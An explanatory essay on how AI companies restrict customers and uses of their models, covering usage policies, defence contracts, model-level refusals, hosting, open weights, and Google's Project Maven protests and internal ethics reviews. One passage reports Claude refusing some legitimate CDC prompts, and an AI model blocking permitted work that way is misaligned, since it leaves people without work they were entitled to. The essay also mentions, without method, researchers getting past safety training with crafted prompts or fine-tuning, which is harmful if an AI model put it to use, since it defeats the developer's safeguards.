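# How AI companies decide which customers and uses to refuse, and whether the refusals last

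## What an AI company can refuse, and by what means

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and their competitors build general-purpose AI models, which learn from very large collections of text or images. Customers can use them for almost any task involving language, code or pictures. The models are dual-use, meaning they can serve civilian purposes as well as military, policing or harmful ones. The same model can summarise insurance claims or intercepted messages, for example. Many developers have therefore published limits on who may buy their models and what buyers may do with them.

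Companies, their employees and governments have argued over limits on the use of AI since 2018, when Google staff protested against the company's work on drone footage for the Pentagon. The argument reached the courts in 2026. Anthropic would not let the Pentagon use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, and the Pentagon responded by designating the company a supply-chain risk. This designation is a US government finding that a supplier's product endangers national security, and it shuts the product out of defence systems.

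### Customers, uses and tasks

A company can adopt a customer restriction, which is a refusal to sell to a class of buyers, whatever they want the product for. In September 2025, Anthropic adopted one against companies controlled from China and other regions it does not serve, even when they buy through a subsidiary incorporated elsewhere. The rule covers a Chinese-owned bakery chain as well as a Chinese arms maker. In *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), Anthropic argued that the law in such regions can compel a company to share data or cooperate with intelligence services.

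A use restriction limits what a customer may do with a product, whoever the customer is. Anthropic restricts weapons-related uses in its *Usage Policy*, whose current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks such documents. Anthropic does not exclude any industry as such, so a missile manufacturer may use Claude to schedule staff holidays but not to work on a guidance system. A use that a company says it will not permit on any terms is usually called a red line. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists mass domestic surveillance as one of OpenAI's red lines.

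If a company recognises a right to refuse, its employees can also decline work on a project for moral reasons without punishment, but a manager can give the work to a colleague and still deliver the product on time. Employees are more likely to stop a sale if they object during internal review, when a committee or specialist office examines a proposed deal or product before it goes ahead.

### Principles, policies and contracts

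A published principle is the easiest restriction for an AI company to make or drop. Love, Solon and Alba (2025) reported in *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles* that Google had removed a section of its AI Principles headed "AI applications we will not pursue", which covered weapons. Customers had never signed it, so Google did not need anyone's consent to remove it. Outsiders also struggle to spot breaches of a principle, because they learn about deals mostly from employees and reporters. A company that finds it has breached a principle can give up the deal or rewrite the principle.

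The company also interprets its principles. In its *Principles for National Security Partnerships*, OpenAI expects its decisions on particular deals to build up into a body of "case law". It promises to share those precedents within the company, subject to legal and security obligations, but does not promise to make them public.

An acceptable-use policy lists what users may not do with a developer's models. It is binding because the developer makes it part of the terms of service or the licence. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, contrasts it with a model card, the information sheet that developers publish alongside a model. A model card may describe some uses as out of scope, but nobody can enforce it as a contract.

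Only the developer can change its usage policy. Anthropic (2024) incorporated its policy into its commercial terms by reference and reserved the power to update it, so customers agree in advance to rules they have not yet read. Revisions are frequent. The changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) has fourteen entries between February 2021 and October 2026.

Enforcement depends on what the developer can observe. Anthropic has a team that monitors use and can warn customers or slow, suspend or end their access. Klyman found that developers rarely disclose how they enforce their policies, and argues that the policies shift responsibility for harm from the developer to the user. He thinks the policies restrain corporate customers, whose lawyers dislike legal risk, but probably do little to change how the average individual behaves.

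A negotiated contract clause differs from both in that neither side can change it alone. OpenAI reached its agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February 2026, and by 2 March the two had added language on the surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wants its suppliers to accept an "any lawful use" clause (also written "all lawful uses"), which lets the government use a model for anything the law allows, with no further limits from the supplier. According to the text OpenAI published, its contract grants use "for all lawful purposes" and then adds limits, some of which refer back to the law. For example, the model may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control.

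OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the government broke these terms, as with any other contract. Termination stops only future use, and the supplier must first learn of the breach.

### Refusals inside the model, and where the model runs

The restrictions so far are all instructions to people, but a developer can also build limits into the product. It can train a model to decline certain requests, often by having people rate sample answers and adjusting the model towards the ones they prefer. It can also run classifiers, which are separate programs that score prompts and answers and block some of them. A company's trained refusals, filters and monitoring make up its safety stack. These measures take effect immediately, without anyone having to prove a breach, and as long as the developer runs the model itself, it can tighten or loosen them without consulting the customer.

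AI models sometimes refuse legitimate requests and sometimes answer harmful ones. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts until Anthropic and its partners arranged suitable access. It is also easy to deliberately make a model answer requests it should refuse. Klyman cites experiments in which researchers got past safety training with carefully worded prompts, or removed it by training the model further through the developer's own customer interface.

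Models also do not refuse military subject matter as such. *ARMOR 2025* (2026) tested 20 models, mostly small or older ones, on questions about military law and rules of engagement. The model that refused most often declined nine questions, or 1.7%. However, a model that will explain when a soldier may open fire might still refuse to pick the target.

How much these measures matter depends on where the model runs. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can inspect traffic, update its filters and cut off a customer. But many customers buy a model through a cloud company, which then holds any record of how they use it. Amazon Web Services (AWS), for example, sells Claude and other models through its Bedrock service. According to AWS's *Data retention*, AWS does not share customers' prompts or the models' answers with the developers. For most models, customers can choose to have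 nothing stored at all.

Anthropic's newest models on Amazon Bedrock, the Claude Fable 5 series, are an exception. Anthropic cannot review the traffic itself, but it makes human review a condition of access. AWS therefore keeps the traffic for up to 30 days and AWS staff may look at it, although some approved customers are exempt. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* explains that AWS can also question a customer about its use and suspend access.

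On a government's closed network, an AI company may be unable to see how its model is used or to shut it down. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), treated it as undisputed that Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts to Claude, or alter or shut down a model once it is in place. OpenAI negotiated a different arrangement, under which it serves the Pentagon only from the cloud, runs its own safety systems there and has security-cleared staff involved. It does not put models on "edge" devices, which are computers in the field, such as the one inside a drone.

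Developers have the least control over models whose weights can be downloaded. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has the file can run the model on a private machine. The developer can attach a licence that prohibits many uses, but it has few ways to find out whether users keep to it. Klyman adds that these are copyright licences, and that it is unclear whether copyright covers model weights. He still expects most private companies to comply, to avoid the risk of a lawsuit.

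### A drone maker wants people labelled

Suppose a drone manufacturer wants a model to mark every person in its aerial images. The manufacturer might be selling to mountain rescue teams, border police or an army, and the images could look much the same in all three cases.

A customer restriction would stop the manufacturer only if, for example, a Chinese parent company controlled it. A principle might not settle the matter either. OpenAI does not rule out all targeting-related uses, but it wants "heightened scrutiny" for systems that automate substantial parts of targeting, so someone there would have to ask what the labels are for.

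The acceptable-use policies are more specific. Anthropic forbids customers to mount weapons on drones, develop targeting software, use Claude for battlefield management, or track people's movements without their consent. It permits aggregated or anonymised analysis, so counting survivors on flooded rooftops appears to be allowed. The standard policy prohibits the army's version, and also the border force's if it involves tracking individuals. OpenAI bans the development and use of weapons and requires customers to get its approval for any national security or police use.

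Even the rescue drone's manufacturer could break a less obvious rule if it used the labelled images to train a small detector that runs on board. Anthropic prohibits training any AI model on Claude's outputs without its authorisation, whatever the purpose. OpenAI prohibits this only for models meant to replace its own, and a drone's person detector is presumably not such a model.

A breach would be easier to notice if the manufacturer's prompts mentioned munitions or strike planning, because a trained refusal or a classifier could react to those terms. If the manufacturer only asks for a box around each person, the request is identical for rescue and for attack, and the safeguards have only the images and the account as evidence. A human reviewer who saw thousands of aerial photographs from a drone company might contact the company. If the manufacturer used the model through AWS, that reviewer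 would have to work for Amazon, and if it picked an older model such as Claude Opus 4.8, there would be no stored traffic to review.

OpenAI argues that its contract cannot lead to a fully autonomous weapon, because the contract allows only cloud use and such a weapon needs a model on the device. That may be right about a drone that chooses whom to attack, but the cloud-only rule does not stop officers from using a cloud model to label people in recorded footage when they plan a strike.

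The manufacturer could also avoid all these companies' servers by downloading a model such as Meta's SAM 3. According to Meta's *SAM 3.1*, the model finds, outlines and tracks objects in images and video from a short text phrase. The manufacturer could use the phrase "person". Meta's *SAM License* (2025) forbids using the model for activities that fall under the US arms-export rules, or for end uses that trade controls prohibit, "including those related to military or warfare purposes". It is not obvious whether this wording covers a legal sale of drones to a friendly army.

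Applicants must give Meta their contact details before they can download SAM 3, and Meta can turn them down, as one student interested in drone footage reported. But the licence allows anyone who has the files to pass them on under the same terms, and in September 2026 a company called Cubert posted its own copy, *SAM 3 (Segment Anything with Concepts) checkpoint (mirror)* (2026). Meta receives no information about how the files are used after download. If it learned of a breach another way, it could terminate the licence, and the manufacturer would then be obliged to delete its copy, which Meta cannot access.

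Meta's original SAM, from April 2023, has no such terms. Roboflow's *Segment Anything Model (SAM)* lists it under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence without use restrictions. The older model outlines whatever a user points to but does not identify it, so the manufacturer would need to add its own detector.

### The terms a large customer signs

The standard policy might never apply to the army in this example. Since at least June 2024, Anthropic's *Usage Policy* has allowed the company to sign contracts with certain government customers that tailor the restrictions to "that customer's public mission and legal authorities". OpenAI also grants case-by-case exceptions to chosen partners.

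AI companies have a legitimate reason to give some government agencies looser rules than the public. An intelligence agency has legal powers that an ordinary subscriber lacks, and rules written for the general public would forbid much of its normal work. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that the Pentagon's version of Anthropic's policy was looser than the commercial one and allowed uses including offensive cyber operations. Large buyers, unlike individual subscribers, can also negotiate their terms.

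The drawback is that outsiders can't see the actual rules. Klyman pointed out that a developer might negotiate custom terms with weapons manufacturers whose work its public policy appears to exclude. When OpenAI announced its Pentagon deal, it released only snippets of the contract, and The Intercept (2026) objected that outsiders couldn't verify the company's account of it. The published policy is a reliable guide to what a small customer may do, but for a defence ministry it is more like a starting point for negotiation.

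A company's announcement that it will not supply its models for some purpose leaves several questions open. Is it refusing a buyer, a use, or only the requests that its filters recognise? Who decides, and who can grant an exception? Does the refusal last when a large contract is at stake or a government applies pressure?

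## 2018–2019: Project Maven and the first pledges

Google accepted a real version of the drone maker's request in September 2017, when it signed a contract to help the Pentagon label objects in drone footage. The Pentagon had set up Project Maven that April to bring in machine learning, because its drones recorded far more video than its analysts could watch. Conger and Cameron reported in *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones* that the first aim was software that could recognise up to 38 categories of object, including vehicles. Maven also let the Pentagon track individuals as they came and went from different places.

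Most Google employees outside the cloud division first heard about the contract in February 2018, five months after it was signed, when word spread on internal message boards and a mailing list. Conger and Cameron made it public in Gizmodo on 6 March. Google told them it was providing programming interfaces for TensorFlow, its open-source machine-learning toolkit. It said the software flagged images for human review and was "for non-offensive uses only".

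Internal documents suggest that Google was more closely involved than this. According to The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018), Google staff visited an air force base in October 2017 to meet the analysts who would use the software, and engineers kept working with the military to improve it. Human review also does little to guarantee that a use is non-offensive, because the analyst who checks the software's labels may be looking for someone to strike.

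Google had kept the work quiet. Its contract ran through an intermediary, ECS Federal, and barred press releases unless both sides agreed. Aileen Black of the defence sales team expected the news to get out anyway and suggested that Google announce it first. Fei-Fei Li, the head scientist at Google Cloud, worried that the press would accuse Google of secretly building AI weapons, and the company made no announcement.

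Diane Greene, who ran Google Cloud, told staff that the deal was worth only $9 million. In a September 2017 email, Black wrote that Google's share was $15 million over 18 months and that spending was budgeted at $250 million a year as the programme grew. The Intercept took the $250 million to be Google's expected revenue, although Black may have meant the Pentagon's whole budget for the project. Either way, Google had more than $15 million at stake. Black also wrote that the Pentagon was speeding up the security certification Google needed for larger government contracts, and called this "priceless".

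### The letter, the resignations and the "Group of Nine"

In April 2018, Google employees sent an open letter to their chief executive, Sundar Pichai. They began by stating that Google "should not be in the business of war" (text in IT-Online, 2018). They wanted Google to cancel Maven, and to publish and enforce a policy that neither the company nor its contractors would ever build "warfare technology".

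Belfield's *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) reports 3,000 signatures that April. The number was close to 4,000 in May and above 4,000 by June, or about 5% of Google's full-time staff, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Google engineers refused to build security tool to win military contracts* (2018).

About a dozen employees resigned, and Gizmodo (2018) spoke to several of them. Some thought that humans, not algorithms, should be responsible for such potentially lethal work, or that Google should not do military work at all. They also complained that executives had become less open and less willing to listen. Google had said in the winter that it was drafting a policy on the use of machine learning, but staff were still waiting for it in May. Tyler Breisacher, a software developer who joined in 2011 and left in April, cited the lack of clear communication about the contract and how the military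 was using Google's software.

Early in 2018, before the letter, a smaller group of engineers in Google's cloud division refused to build an "air gap", a security feature that physically separates one customer's computers from everyone else's. Google needed it to compete for sensitive military contracts. After hearing their objections, Urs Hölzle, Google's top technical executive, said the company would postpone the feature, according to one of BNN Bloomberg's sources. Colleagues called the engineers the "Group of Nine", and current and former employees credited them with setting off the larger protests.

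Greene defended Maven to staff and held debates with speakers on both sides. In May, Gizmodo judged that the pressure had done little to sway the company. But on 1 June, Greene told cloud staff that the contract would lapse in March 2019 with "no follow-on to Maven", according to Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). Greene said that Google would not choose to pursue Maven now because the backlash had been terrible for the company, according to a Gizmodo report excerpted in Slashdot's *Google Plans Not To Renew its Contract for Project Maven*.

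The signatories had asked Google to cancel the contract, but the company let it run for its remaining nine months. Project Maven continued with other contractors.

### What Google promised, and what it kept open

On 7 June, Google published its AI Principles. Most of the document consists of broad objectives, such as avoiding unfair bias. Google answered the letter in the list of "AI applications we will not pursue", which it removed in 2025.

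Google ruled out weapons and other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" is "to cause or directly facilitate injury ...". It also ruled out technologies that "gather or use information for surveillance violating internationally accepted norms", and those whose purpose conflicts with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. The remaining item on the list, on technology likely to cause overall harm, allowed Google to go ahead if it believed that the benefits substantially outweighed the risks.

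Directly below the list, Google wrote that "we will continue our work with governments and the military in many other areas". Its examples were cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. The same day, Greene told customers in *Incorporating Google's AI Principles into Google Cloud* (2018) that Google would not support AI for "weaponized systems" but was still doing everything it could within the guidelines to support the military.

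These words might not have ruled out Maven. Google could have argued that the software's principal purpose was to sort video, and that a label does not "directly" facilitate an injury if a human checks it first. An opponent could reply that finding people for a drone to strike does directly facilitate injuring them. The surveillance clause does not settle the question either, because Google did not say which international norms it meant.

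Greene had also told staff that Google "will not pursue similar DoD [Department of Defense] contracts". Before the principles appeared, BNN Bloomberg (2018) pointed out that Google would have to define "similar". The principles don't define it. They do include some sensible questions about dual-use technology that someone at Google still had to answer for each deal, such as how easily the technology could be adapted to a harmful use, and whether Google is supplying a general-purpose tool or a custom system.

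### The withdrawal from JEDI

The first large contract to come up under the principles was the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI), a Pentagon cloud-computing project worth up to $10 billion over ten years. Google dropped out in October 2018, four days before bids were due.

The Spokesman-Review's *Google bows out of Pentagon’s $10 billion cloud-computing race* quotes Google's two reasons for withdrawing. Google "couldn't be assured" that the work would align with its AI principles, and parts of the contract required government certifications it did not have. Google also objected that the Pentagon would award the whole contract to one supplier, and said it would otherwise have submitted "a compelling solution for portions of it".

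JEDI is therefore weak evidence that the principles lost Google a contract it could have won. Amazon and Microsoft already had the certifications for handling secret data, and many competitors thought the Pentagon had written its requirements with Amazon in mind. Google's interest in bidding for portions of the project suggests that it did not consider all of it off limits. Still, the worry about whether the project would align with Google's principles was reasonable, because Pentagon officials expected to use the JEDI cloud as a basis for future military systems, and the winner might have had little control over them.

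The Group of Nine may have mattered more here than the published principles. BNN Bloomberg warned in June that Google might struggle to win parts of JEDI without the air gap. If postponing the air gap delayed Google's certification, these few engineers had made the bid harder months before anyone needed to interpret the principles. This is only a possibility, because Google trailed its rivals on certification anyway.

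Google stayed in the defence market. Black told a reporter that the company was "heavily pursuing" Pentagon contracts open to several cloud suppliers (Edwards, 2018).

### Microsoft, Amazon and Salesforce

Employees at other companies wrote their own letters in June 2018, while the Trump administration was separating migrant children from their parents at the Mexican border. At Microsoft, more than 100 people signed a letter against a $19.4 million contract with US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). They asked Microsoft to cancel the contract and to stop working with clients who violate international human rights law, Gizmodo reported. A company blog post from January promoting the work with ICE had resurfaced on social media and prompted the letter.

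Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, called the border policy "cruel and abusive" and said Microsoft's technology was not helping to separate families, according to GeekWire. But he kept the contract, Bach (2018) reported in *CEO Satya Nadella Says He’s Against Family Separation*.

Amazon employees asked the company to stop selling face-recognition software to police forces. Staff at Salesforce, which sells software for managing customer records, objected to a contract with US Customs and Border Protection. Neither company gave in at the time. In February 2019, Microsoft employees wrote again, this time to oppose a contract to supply the US Army with augmented-reality headsets, but Microsoft kept that contract too.

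The smallest of these contracts was between ICE and GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary that hosts software code, and was worth roughly $200,000. GitHub's chief executive, Nat Friedman, defended renewing it in October 2019. GitHub staff protested, and Microsoft employees circulated a letter supporting them, Fortune (2019) reported. The contract would have been easy to give up if management had only been weighing the revenue against the trouble.

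Microsoft had set out its general position a year earlier, about two weeks after Google left the JEDI competition. In *Technology and the US military* (2018), Microsoft president Brad Smith confirmed that the company was bidding for JEDI and promised that the armed forces would have access to "the best technology that we create". His main argument was that elected civilians control the US military, so the political process should settle how it uses AI. He also argued that a company that withdraws from the market has less opportunity to influence that debate.

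The argument about influence is the weaker one. Belfield describes how AI researchers helped get autonomous weapons onto the agenda of United Nations arms talks through open letters and conversations with diplomats, without selling anything to an army. The argument about democracy is harder to answer. Google's protesters could say that a company need not supply everything a legitimate government asks for, but they were also asking a private firm to deny the military a tool that no law prohibited.

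Smith offered employees who disagreed "talent mobility". Those who wanted to work on something else, for whatever reason, could look for another job within Microsoft with help from human resources. This is of some use to an engineer with moral objections, particularly in a company large enough to have many vacancies. But Smith did not promise that a suitable post would exist, or that staff could refuse a task and keep their current job. The offer also removes objectors from the projects where their refusal might cause a delay.

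### Why staff had power, and why it often failed

Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, attributes AI workers' influence over their employers partly to their bargaining power, defined as the ability to impose costs on the other side for failing to agree while avoiding or absorbing one's own. AI specialists were scarce, with estimates of the worldwide pool ranging from about 22,000 to 300,000 people, and even newcomers to the industry could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year. Workers who left could easily find other jobs, and their employers could not easily replace them.

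They also seemed willing to leave. In a small British survey that Belfield cites, 16% of AI workers had left a company over a product they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of all technology workers. Companies that sell to the public had another reason to listen, because they depend on their reputation with consumers.

The other part of the explanation is a shared culture. AI researchers attended the same few conferences, published in the same places and held similar views about their responsibilities, so they could organise quickly and speak with authority. In April 2018, 50 of them announced a boycott of KAIST, a South Korean university, over a research centre it had opened with an arms company. KAIST soon stated that it would not work on autonomous weapons. It wanted the researchers' collaboration, which they could withhold, and it gave up little by reassuring them.

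Belfield also saw weaknesses. Few technology workers belonged to a union, and many had signed non-disclosure agreements that could silence them even after they left. More graduates would soon enter the field, and companies might come to need fewer researchers as they moved from inventing AI systems to applying them.

The scarcity of specialists does not explain very well which protests succeeded. Microsoft, Amazon and Google hired from the same labour market, so their specialists should have had similar power. Protests over face recognition and augmented-reality headsets failed even though both technologies required specialists. Scarcity might explain the failure of protests over ICE contracts, since ICE was arguably buying fairly ordinary cloud services that did not depend on rare skills.

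Not everyone who influenced Google was hard to replace, either. Breisacher worked on infrastructure. BNN Bloomberg described the air gap as not very difficult technically and said Google could easily find other engineers to build it. The Group of Nine seem to have succeeded because their colleagues and managers respected them, which fits Belfield's point about culture better than the one about supply.

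The protests also differed in scale. About one in twenty Google employees signed, and some of their colleagues resigned or refused work. Microsoft's first letter had about a hundred signatories from a workforce of well over 100,000. Google's managers had also damaged their position by concealing the contract and misstating its value. In an email on 8 June, a week after giving up on renewal, Greene admitted that the $9 million figure was wrong and wrote of a "trust issue" with staff. Greene had not corrected it sooner for fear that the correction would leak and produce more bad press.

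The largest difference between the companies was probably their history of military work. Google had mostly avoided it, and many of its employees had joined with that understanding. Microsoft had supplied the Pentagon for four decades and said it was proud to. If it had dropped ICE on moral grounds, it would have had to explain why it kept its other government customers, which might be why even a $200,000 contract seemed worth defending. This explanation is a guess from a handful of cases. With only one clear victory over a military contract, nobody can confidently separate the effects of culture, talent and bad publicity.

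Google employees also lost some of the tools that had helped them organise. Laura Nolan, who had resigned over Maven, later said that the company responded by closing many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. Beatrice Nolan reports in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (2026) that this was one reason staff had less influence over a new Pentagon deal eight years later.

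### Dragonfly

Two months after Google published its principles, employees learned of another secret project, Dragonfly, a version of its search engine that would comply with Chinese censorship. When Google left the JEDI competition that October, some critics asked why its principles kept it from pursuing a Pentagon contract but not from developing Dragonfly, as Detrick (2018) noted in *Google Passes on a $10 Billion Pentagon Cloud Contract*. The comparison was awkward because Google had just promised not to build technology whose purpose contravenes human rights.

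Staff wrote another open letter. In July 2019, a Google executive told the US Senate that the company had ended the project. The protesters got what they wanted, although politicians and human rights groups had also been pressing Google.

Two of the employees who circulated the letter doubted that staff could keep organising against each new project. In an anonymous email that Belfield quotes, they called this "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole" and wrote that it "cannot be our only safeguard against unethical decisions". Staff also can't oppose a project until they know about it, and before Google signed the Maven contract, only a few people, including the sales team, knew enough to object.

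## From 2019: who inside the company decides

By the time Google ended Dragonfly, it had a formal internal review meant to catch such projects before staff had to. Google announced the review, which covered new projects, products and deals, in December 2018, six months after publishing its principles. It had already completed more than 100 reviews, but Business Insider reported that Dragonfly was not among them, and Google did not immediately explain why.

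Microsoft and IBM set up ethics committees around the same time. All three companies' committees have blocked or restricted products, and some have turned down customers. But a committee can only stop projects that reach it, and senior executives can still make the decision themselves.

### How a case moves through Google

A case usually starts with the team that wants to build or sell something. According to Google's *The AI Principles Review Process*, any team can ask for advice, and reviewers also look through new research papers and product ideas without being asked. They identify the principles that apply, estimate the likely benefits and harms, and consult colleagues who specialise in areas such as privacy or security. They also follow precedents from decisions about other products.

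The original structure had three levels. A "responsible innovation" team, which included ethicists, social scientists, human rights specialists and lawyers, made the first assessment. Senior experts from across Alphabet, Google's parent company, advised on the technology. A council of senior executives took the hardest cases.

By 2022, Google had carried out thousands of reviews and given some divisions their own committees, according to its *An update on our work in responsible innovation*. Reviewers could approve a project, approve it with conditions or reject it. If a new application might affect several product areas, the executives on the Advanced Technology Review Council made the final decision. Google wrote that a team "can request" a review before launch. If requesting one was optional, managers of a sensitive project could have avoided review by not asking.

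Google's cloud division, which had sold the Maven work, reviewed customer deals separately from products. *Taking care of business with Responsible AI* (Frey, 2020) explains that reviewers looked at deals well before anyone signed them. They concentrated on custom work and unusual uses because Google had already reviewed its standard products. Relying on those earlier reviews saves time, but it works better for a translation tool than for a general-purpose model, whose risks depend mostly on what the customer does with it.

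Google's deal committee, known internally as Lemonaid, consisted of about 20 managers, social scientists and engineers. In September 2020, a financial firm wanted Google's help in deciding whom to lend money to. Google expected AI credit scoring to become a market worth billions of dollars a year. But in October the committee voted unanimously against the project because a system trained on past lending could repeat past discrimination, according to Reuters' *Voice mimicry and mind control* (2021). The committee then barred all deals related to creditworthiness until researchers had found better ways to deal with the bias.

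Fortune (2022) reported that Lemonaid also turned down a customer who wanted to measure support centre callers' stress from their breathing and tone of voice, again because of concerns about racial or ethnic bias. The people who made these refusals had no sales targets. At least one refusal closed off a large market, but Google had not yet entered it and so had no existing customers there to lose.

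Google seems to have been more hesitant to withdraw products it already sold than to block new ones. The executive council blocked new services for reading emotions, partly because people in different cultures express feelings differently. A 2015 service that sorted photographs of faces into joy, sorrow, anger and surprise was only put under review.

Outsiders see few of these decisions. Frey argued that Google cannot publish all of them because of customers' privacy, and that explaining how it decides is enough to build trust. Jascha Galaski of the Civil Liberties Union for Europe told Reuters that transparent and independent company committees might be the best solution but were not realistic.

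### Microsoft's sensitive-uses review

Microsoft has published more figures about its review. Its Office of Responsible AI examines a proposal if foreseeable use or misuse could have any of three effects, which Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) lists:

- a consequential effect on someone's legal status or life opportunities
- significant physical or psychological injury
- a restriction of human rights, for example through cameras in public spaces that discourage people from assembling

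A drone maker that asked Microsoft to build it a system for labelling people would probably meet at least one of these criteria, whether it sold to the border police or to an army.

The office has processed more than 1,900 submissions since 2019, including more than 450 between July 2025 and June 2026. Nearly 30% of that year's cases, or roughly 130, involved custom systems for particular customers. About a fifth of these were in healthcare and life sciences, and a tenth were in financial services.

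The number of submissions doesn't measure how often Microsoft refused. Microsoft says it has declined to build and deploy specific applications, according to Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech*. Even a refusal rate would be hard to interpret, because teams may drop or change proposals they expect to fail.

Microsoft describes the office's role as giving guidance, but its reviewers have held up at least one product, debating for more than two years over software that can reproduce a person's voice from a short sample. The software could restore speech to people who had lost it, or help someone fake a politician's words. The panel consulted Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, and allowed a full release in February 2021 on condition that the person whose voice was copied had consented and that trained staff approved each purchase.

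Smith also leads the Responsible AI Council with Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer. The council oversees the whole programme, whose leaders report to a committee of Microsoft's board of directors. Senior support gives the reviewers authority over product teams but leaves them poorly placed to resist Smith or Scott.

Companies can also dismiss their ethics staff. Bove (2023), in *Microsoft and Amazon have cut their AI ethics teams*, described such cuts while technology companies were racing to release AI products. Microsoft kept its sensitive-uses review. Frimpong (2026), in *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, argues that competition can also weaken a review without abolishing it, if deadlines get shorter or reviewers lose the power to take a case higher. This is plausible, but Frimpong relies on public documents, which seldom record cases where managers ignored a committee.

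### What engineers and product managers feel able to do

An internal review works better if the people building a product raise their concerns. Widder, Zhen and colleagues (*It's about power*, 2023) surveyed 115 people who work with software about their ethical concerns at work, and interviewed 21 of them. The most common concern was military use, which 17 people raised. Five had worked on navigation software for autonomous drones.

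People who have had such concerns were more likely to answer, so the survey cannot show how common the concerns are. IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) describes a survey of 421 developers in which more than half regretted the social impact of a project at their current company. Still, 74% said they would build a feature that restricted certain freedoms, such as a security tool that surveils citizens.

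Widder and colleagues found that an objection was easier to resolve if it did not threaten what the organisation wanted. An engineer who questioned a safety simulation for construction cranes got a full investigation, which found a data-entry error. Another, at a payday lender, thought objecting was pointless because the lending was the whole business. Objections to military work can be of either kind, since an engineer may want a safer drone or may not want the company to sell drones to an army at all.

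Some engineers presented a moral objection as a practical one. One researcher worried that a system for identifying people in photographs would lead to surveillance. The researcher told managers that the team was too small to build it, and persuaded them to build a tool that only checks whether two photographs show the same person instead.

Others refused outright, deliberately did poor work or moved to another project. One respondent's employer had a policy letting anyone opt out of software projects involving military use. But projects often continued after someone moved or resigned. "I didn't kill the project, but I also didn't contribute to it," one respondent wrote. Another turned down a contract and saw the company hire someone else. Some projects did end, including one that the client cancelled after a contractor quit.

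Whether people could afford to lose their jobs also mattered. Some had savings or parents who could support them. Others had families to feed, or were on US work visas and would have to leave the country if they did not find another job quickly. Belfield's point about the bargaining power of scarce specialists therefore applies to some engineers much more than others.

*Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (Smith, Luka and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 25 product managers and a survey of 303 people in product roles. The managers mostly saw themselves as upholding standards that their leaders had set, and expected specialist teams or senior managers to make the ethical decisions. One simply trusted that colleagues had already approved a tool as responsible. Engineers, however, often regard product managers as the people who decide. In the survey, 77% said that a lack of clarity about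 what responsibility looks like was a challenge for them or their team.

Smith and colleagues also found that respondents who said their leaders were committed to responsible AI had 1.9 to 4.4 times higher odds of having adopted a given safeguard, depending on the safeguard. The study relies on people's accounts of their own behaviour, and Google funded it. Conscientious managers may also be more likely to notice what their leaders say about ethics. But if engineers wait for product managers and product managers wait for executives, nobody may act on a concern that many people in the company share.

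### Outside advisers at Google and Axon

Google had also promised to consult people outside the company. In March 2019, it announced an eight-member Advanced Technology External Advisory Council. The council was to discuss questions such as whether Google should use its AI to improve military drones, according to ITPro's *Google scraps embattled AI ethics board after a week*.

Employees objected to council member Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on LGBTQ rights. Another member resigned, and Google dissolved the council after about a week. The staff had a reasonable complaint about who would advise Google on fairness. But they also lost outsiders who might have questioned another project like Maven, and the internal committees continued without them.

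The ethics board at Axon, which makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras, lasted longer and had some influence. In 2019, it advised against putting face recognition on body cameras, and Axon agreed. In 2022, the board voted 8–4 against a small police trial of drones armed with Tasers.

A few weeks later, after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced that the company would develop Taser drones to stop school shootings. The plan went well beyond the trial the board had rejected. Nine of the board's twelve members resigned, and Smith paused the project.

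The board had no veto, so Smith could ignore its vote. The members got a result by resigning publicly, much as Google's engineers had over Maven. Each member could resign only once, and the resignations left Axon with few of the advisers who had opposed the drones.

### Face recognition and the chief executives

Chief executives can also impose limits that no committee has proposed. Over four days in June 2020, after a police officer in Minneapolis murdered George Floyd, IBM, Amazon and Microsoft all announced limits on face recognition.

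IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, told Congress in a letter that the company no longer offered general-purpose face recognition or analysis software. Early in the pandemic, IBM's ethics board, a group of about 20 department leaders, had already declined a client's request for a system to spot fevers and face coverings. According to Reuters, the board concluded that manual checks would be enough and intrude less on privacy. Krishna's later decision applied to every buyer, although the words "general purpose" left room for specialised systems.

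Amazon announced a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition, its face-recognition service. It hoped this would give Congress time to pass suitable rules, and it exempted groups that look for missing children and trafficking victims. Amazon made the announcement in an unsigned post, so it is unclear who made the decision. Its employees had asked it to stop selling the service to police two years earlier.

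The next day, Brad Smith said that Microsoft would not sell face recognition to US police departments until a national law grounded in human rights governed its use. This customer restriction had no end date, but it cost Microsoft little at first because, according to Smith, the company had no such customers. His statement did not mention federal agencies or police forces abroad.

The wording affected what each company had to do next. IBM would have to bring back a product to reverse its decision. Amazon's limit would have expired if the company had not extended it until further notice in May 2021. Its service terms later described a narrower limit, on police use of face comparison in criminal investigations, with an exception for missing people. Microsoft put its limit into the terms of its cloud service, which prohibited use "by or for" US police departments.

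Google had less to withdraw because its reviewers had held back a general-purpose face-recognition service in 2018. It later released a narrow tool for recognising celebrities. An early review can prevent a sale without public controversy. Executives at the other companies acted only after a national crisis, but they could stop sales to thousands of potential customers with a single announcement.

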